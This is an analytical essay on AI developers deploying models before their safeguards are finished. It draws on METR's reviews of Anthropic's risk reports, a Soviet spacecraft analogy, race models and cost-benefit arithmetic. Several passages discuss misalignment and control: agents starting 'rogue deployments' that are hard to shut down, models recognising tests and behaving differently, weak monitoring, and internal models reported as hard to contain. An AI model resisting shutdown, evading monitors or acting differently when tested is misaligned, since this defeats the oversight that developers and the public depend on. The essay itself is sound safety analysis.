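Anthropic's case on misalignment (models not behaving as intended) rested on eight claims. The main ones were that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that they were unlikely to be badly misaligned, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were. Anthropic was least confident in its safeguards in the case where it would need them most, when a model was misaligned in everything it did and nobody had noticed. It thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm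 in that case.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

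METR had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such an unflattering review appear.

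METR considered Anthropic's models safe without fully adequate safeguards because they probably could not cause a catastrophe even if they misbehaved. This reasoning resembles Korolev's trust in his booster.

For the weaker models of a few years ago, the inability argument was a better reason for confidence than any Korolev had. A fuelled rocket can always explode, but a model that cannot carry out a long deception will not succeed at one, however badly it behaves.

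A harmless year with an old AI model is weak evidence about its successor, because developers keep replacing their models with ones they have built to be more capable. The R-7 became more reliable as engineers found and fixed its faults, and they learned a little about the next flight of the 11A57 from each one before it. Korolev would have learned less from past flights if he had fitted a more powerful engine after every launch.

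A simple formula shows how quickly the argument can fail:

risk of catastrophe = c × m × s

Here c is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, m is the chance that it would try, and s is the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Suppose c is 1 per cent, m is 5 per cent and s is 50 per cent. The risk is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. If c is 50 per cent for the next model and m and s stay the same, the risk is 1 in 80. To bring it back to 1 in 4,000, the developer would need to reduce s to 1 per cent.

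These numbers are invented, but safeguards that fail half the time can look adequate until models become more capable. The formula also understates the risk, because a more capable model is probably better at getting past safeguards, so s would rise with c.

### Why inability is getting harder to show

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected agents to become substantially better at preventing a shutdown within months.

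*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk very low in February 2026 but raised it to low in August because of the hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE.

Testers are also running out of tasks that the best models fail, and they need such failures to show that a model lacks an ability. Before Claude Mythos 5 launched in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on earlier trends and on a little information from Anthropic.

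Even a failure is less conclusive for a model than for a rocket engine, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

Surveying the staff who use a model is a poor substitute for testing it. In February Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model lacked the necessary capabilities.

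By November METR was less comfortable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt preparation while the inability argument still holds. If a company cannot tell whether its models have crossed the threshold, it should probably prepare as if they had.

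### The models that employees fear

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

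Employees at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the most capable models would then run where the fewest people can check on them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

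Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and the Hugging Face break-in makes their fears credible. But Mills does not name the sources or say which models they meant. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The story is good evidence that many employees are worried, but much weaker evidence about which safeguards are missing.

### The four-part test inside the laboratories

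The Voskhod pattern is harder to identify inside a laboratory than in a public release because internal use rarely has an announced date. The table gives the most likely answers for four cases.

| Internal use | Had the developer judged the safeguard necessary? | Was it unfinished? | Did a date or rival drive the timing? | Did the developer trust that failure was unlikely? | Voskhod pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
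| OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face break-in | Isolation, yes; other safeguards during a test, no sign of it | OpenAI had switched other safeguards off | No sign of it | Apparently | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents under incomplete monitoring | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Possibly |
| Anthropic's Model 2 in staff use | Yes | Weak, but perhaps not missing | Unknown | Yes | Too little evidence |
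| The strongest unreleased models in November 2026 | Many employees think more is needed | Reportedly | Unknown | Unknown | Too little evidence |

OpenAI's use of agents is the closest parallel to Voskhod. The company was building a monitoring system because it thought it needed one, and it let the agents work before the system covered all of them. Competition was a possible motive, since waiting would have slowed OpenAI's research and its competitors were using agents too, but we don't know whether it caused the decision.

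OpenAI's training may be another case. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation that it wanted developers to produce before continuing frontier training runs. If it continued such runs in the meantime, it did so without something it had called necessary. Having to write the documentation would force the company to check its safeguards before continuing, though the documentation is not itself a safeguard.

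Anthropic's Model 2 is harder to judge. METR's published conclusions do not make clear which parts of the monitoring were missing and which were only weak. Competition clearly matters to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic explained that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how close the models are to the point where the inability argument fails.

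Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies also reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents. Like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, this is better evidence that AI companies respond to bad results than that they wait until their safeguards are finished.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that the companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. Outside reviewers have also worked under constraints. In its study of the four companies, METR let any of them withdraw silently, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR acknowledged this openly, along with its need to stay on good terms with the companies it was assessing.

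*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its systems that employees have. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. For each model, these reviewers could establish when staff and agents began using it, when its monitoring started to work, and why the company did not wait. Those facts would settle most of the unknowns in the table if the companies let the reviewers publish them.

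## When release comes before safeguards, and when that can be defended

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because its safeguards for general use were not ready. Nine months earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, probably before its filters against biological weapons worked. Both companies had strong rivals, so competition alone can't explain why only one waited.

Five conditions could plausibly push a developer to proceed without a safeguard: a rival close behind, a safeguard that normal operation does not need, a run of past successes, objectors who have no veto, and decision-makers who will not bear the harm. Voskhod met all five, with a partial exception to the last, because Feoktistov helped to shape the decision and then flew on the mission himself. Comparing Voskhod with other cases gives some idea of which conditions matter most.

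| Case | Rival close behind | Safeguard not needed in normal operation | Run of successes | Objectors without a veto | Deciders spared the harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voskhod, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but Feoktistov | Flew without an escape tower |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Not at that moment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Flew without a successful test flight |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Mostly | Probably came out before its filters |
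| OpenAI's internal agents, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Mostly | Ran under incomplete monitoring |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Less close | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Mostly | Anthropic limited access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Mostly | OpenAI cancelled it |

### What pushes a developer to go ahead

Whether developers delay a release for a safeguard seems to depend mostly on whether normal operation needs it. Korolev stopped for a month to fix the parachute but would not wait for the escape tower. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, whose dishonesty any customer might have encountered, but let its agents work before its monitoring covered all of them. Almost no customers would notice that a model lacked a filter against weapons questions, and some would be glad not to have one.

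There are exceptions, such as Voskhod's spare braking engine, which took little extra time to add. So developers seem to skip this kind of safeguard mainly when finishing it would make them miss a date they care about.

A rival often sets that date, but an anniversary can too. When Soyuz 1 flew, NASA had stopped launching crews after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967. Brezhnev and Ustinov pressed for the flight anyway. Anthropic had more room to delay than most developers when it held Mythos back, because the model was ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

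In an experiment on rivalry, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

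Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of choosing it next. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often, though that result was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

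A run of successes makes a launch easier to approve, but developers sometimes launch after failures too. Soyuz 1 flew after three failed attempts at a test flight, and xAI launched Grok 4 the same week an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler.

The last two conditions are harder to judge because they hardly vary across these cases. Kamanin could not have stopped Voskhod by himself, and no outsider could have stopped Grok 4 or forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos. Giving objectors a veto might make a large difference, but none of these cases can show whether it would.

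Making decision-makers share the danger may help less than one would hope. Feoktistov proposed removing the ejection seats from a ship he was going to fly in. Players in the experiment bore their own risk and still often chose Unsafe when that risk could reach 90 per cent.

### The mathematics of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

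A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − h, where h measures hostility. At h = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at h = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled any of them is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × h. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

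s × h / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (h × n)

If this exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1 and two fully hostile teams, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent.

The formulas are longer when teams know their own skill or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, where skill can affect a team's score twice as much as safety can.

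| Teams | Hostility (h) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, so does knowing how close rivals are, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own further.

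Voskhod fits this quite well. NASA's plans for Gemini were public, so Soviet officials knew roughly how long they had before it flew, and that a crew of two would only match it. They could therefore choose a flight just risky enough to win.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, while AI companies release new systems every few months and can recover from losing a round. The teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond when a rival becomes more careful.

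### What rivals can see

Allowing companies to respond to each other changes the result about information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. Both may continue until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably a reckless firm that will never stop.

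A company that publishes the abilities of its unreleased models may speed up the race, because rivals who learn that a competitor is close behind have a reason to hurry. If the company instead pauses and lets outsiders confirm it, its rivals have a reason to pause as well, which may slow the race down.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show how hard it is to separate the two. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but rivals had to take them largely on trust.

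Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also consider firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the most capable model is ahead of the safety research. Two equally advanced firms would both earn more by keeping pace with that research than by racing if:

yearly chance of disaster from racing > (1 − g) × k

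Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible speed of AI development, and k is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race. If g is one half and k is 20 per cent, the threshold is 10 per cent a year.

That is an alarmingly high number. At 8 per cent a year, both firms would do better by racing, because they count only the profits they would lose in a disaster and not the harm to everyone else. Even above the threshold, they may race if each expects the other to. Keeping to a safe pace is also harder if they can hide their internal models, since one can build up a lead before the other notices.

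### Attempts to change the incentives

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions.

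Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. But in a race, slowing down alone is the step a company has most reason to avoid. The complaint cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs treat the statement as a sign of collusion, but it is also good evidence that rivalry discourages caution.

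The plaintiffs still have a point, because a private agreement among the largest companies would have no outside check and might suit them for other reasons. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow conversations about safety, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, doubted the companies were sincere. By October the Trump administration was calling their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

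Companies may be able to coordinate without a federal exemption. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that state governments can already permit this kind of coordination. Most of the experts who answered a question on the subject in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. With clear guidance, companies would at least know which conversations they can have without being sued.

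On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The laboratories could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also argue that it is essential to keep building smarter AI.

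This could weaken two of the five conditions. A laboratory would need the safeguard to continue, much as Voskhod needed its parachute, and waiting for it would not give rivals the lead, since they would face the same limit. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Without someone to check, no company could be confident that the others had stopped.

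Altman and Brockman suggest judging ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after the model has been pretrained to predict a huge amount of text, but before reinforcement learning.

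Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which includes much of their skill at coding and science. Kaplan added that companies could game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious because both companies had recently slowed this kind of training for safety reasons.

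A limit also requires a way to measure the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for the public to follow: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The oversight figure comes closest to what an outsider would need to spot a missing safeguard.

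### The best case for going first

A developer can defend an early release without claiming it is safe. One good reason is that safeguards improve through use. The developer's testers can't think of everything that millions of people will try, and each new jailbreak helps the developer improve its filters. A developer that waits for a perfect filter may never release its model.

But learning from release works much better for common, minor failures than for rare disasters. A company can learn from 10,000 wrongly blocked requests, but an attack with a biological weapon would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. The company can also learn a lot by releasing the model to a small group of users first.

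Early access can also give defenders a head start on attackers, as it did with Mythos Preview. That is a strong argument for giving defenders a model first, but it only weakly supports releasing the model to everyone at once, because attackers would get it as soon as defenders did.

Delay also does harm. If a model would help a doctor find the right diagnosis, some patients will be worse off for every week it stays in the laboratory. People who call for caution tend to forget these patients because nobody can identify them. But doctors still have the previous model, so patients lose only the improvement the new model would bring.

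The argument from rivals is harder to answer. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model without filters, waiting will not prevent much harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that releases first because of its rivals therefore gives them a reason to hurry.

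### A worked example

Suppose a company has a new model ready, but its filter against dangerous hacking will take another ten weeks. Twenty million people would use the model in that time, and each would get $1.50 more value a week from it than from the old one. Releasing it now is therefore worth $300 million to them.

The expected cost is p × u × e, the formula for the added risk on Voskhod, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Let p be 5 per cent, the chance that somebody will get past the model's training and attempt a serious attack with it in the first year. Ten weeks is about a fifth of a year, so u is 0.2. The filter would stop 80 per cent of these attacks, so e is 0.8. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected loss from releasing early is:

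0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $80 million

That is well below $300 million, so the company can defend going ahead. The table changes one input at a time.

| What changes | New value | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $80 million | Release now |
| Chance of an attack (p) | 15% | $240 million | Release now |
| Share of attacks before the filter is ready (u) | 0.6 | $240 million | Release now |
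| Share of attacks the filter would stop (e) | 1 | $100 million | Release now |
| Size of the loss (L) | $1 trillion | $8 billion | Wait |

The result depends mainly on L, the size of the loss. Neither u nor e can exceed 1, and even if both were 1, the expected loss would be only $500 million. But L could easily be a thousand times larger for one model than for another, depending on what each can help people do. With the other inputs unchanged, the company should wait if L exceeds $37.5 billion.

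A company facing a possible loss of $1 trillion could still justify an early release if it could show that p was below about 1 in 530. This is a quantitative version of the inability argument, but a few weeks of testing can't establish that p is that low for the most capable models.

If the company is worth $30 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much damage an attack does. Its own expected loss is then at most $240 million, so it might release the model even though the expected loss to everyone is $8 billion.

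A reckless rival would change the calculation less than companies tend to suggest. If half of the attackers the filter would stop could use the rival's model instead, e would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With $1 trillion at stake, the expected loss would still be $4 billion.

Staged access can be worthwhile when a full release is not. Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion and a full release has an expected loss of $800 million. If giving the model only to selected defenders cut p to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $32 million. The company could justify this limited release if the defenders gained $60 million from having the model early.

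### Where a rocket launch is a poor guide

Voskhod's crew very probably knew that they had no way to escape a failing booster. Most of the people an AI-assisted attack might harm never agreed to the risk and may not have heard of the model. Such an attack could also harm far more people. A 2.2 per cent added risk of death for three men amounts to about 0.07 expected deaths. If releasing a model early added a 0.8 per cent risk of an attack that killed a million people, the expected deaths would be 8,000. An AI developer therefore needs a much better reason to go ahead than Korolev had, even if its chance of disaster is lower.

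Voskhod's period without protection also ended by itself after 44 seconds, while an AI model's lasts until somebody finishes the safeguard. If the chance of a serious failure is 1 in 10,000 each day, it is about 0.07 per cent over a week and 3.6 per cent over a year. A company might reasonably accept the weekly risk, then end up taking the yearly one because it keeps postponing the safeguard.

Copies of an AI model can all share one fault. If a thousand rockets each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about ten crews would probably be lost, but engineers could ground the remaining rockets after the first loss. If a thousand copies of a model share a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of being disastrous, either none of them fails or all of them can. The average loss is the same, but the company may not see a smaller failure first that would warn it of the flaw. The two Soyuz ships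 prepared for April 1967 similarly shared a parachute fault.

OKB-1 also had a record of 128 launches from which to estimate p. An AI developer has little comparable evidence about harms that no earlier model could have caused. If a developer is 90 per cent sure that p is 1 per cent but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that p is 50 per cent, its average estimate should be 5.9 per cent, most of which comes from the possibility it thinks unlikely. If it used only its best guess of 1 per cent, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly six.

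The ability to withdraw a model is the one large difference in the developer's favour. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas nobody could recall Voskhod after launch. This ability reduces both u and L for harms that build up slowly and that the company notices. It does much less against a single dangerous answer, which a user can copy before anyone intervenes.

A developer gives up this advantage if it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the worked example, nobody could be sure of adding the filter to every copy later, so u would rise from 0.2 to 1. Even with the original $10 billion attack, the expected first-year loss would be $400 million, more than the early release was worth. Publishing weights has other benefits, such as letting independent researchers study the model, but they would have to outweigh a danger that lasts as long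 as anyone keeps a copy.
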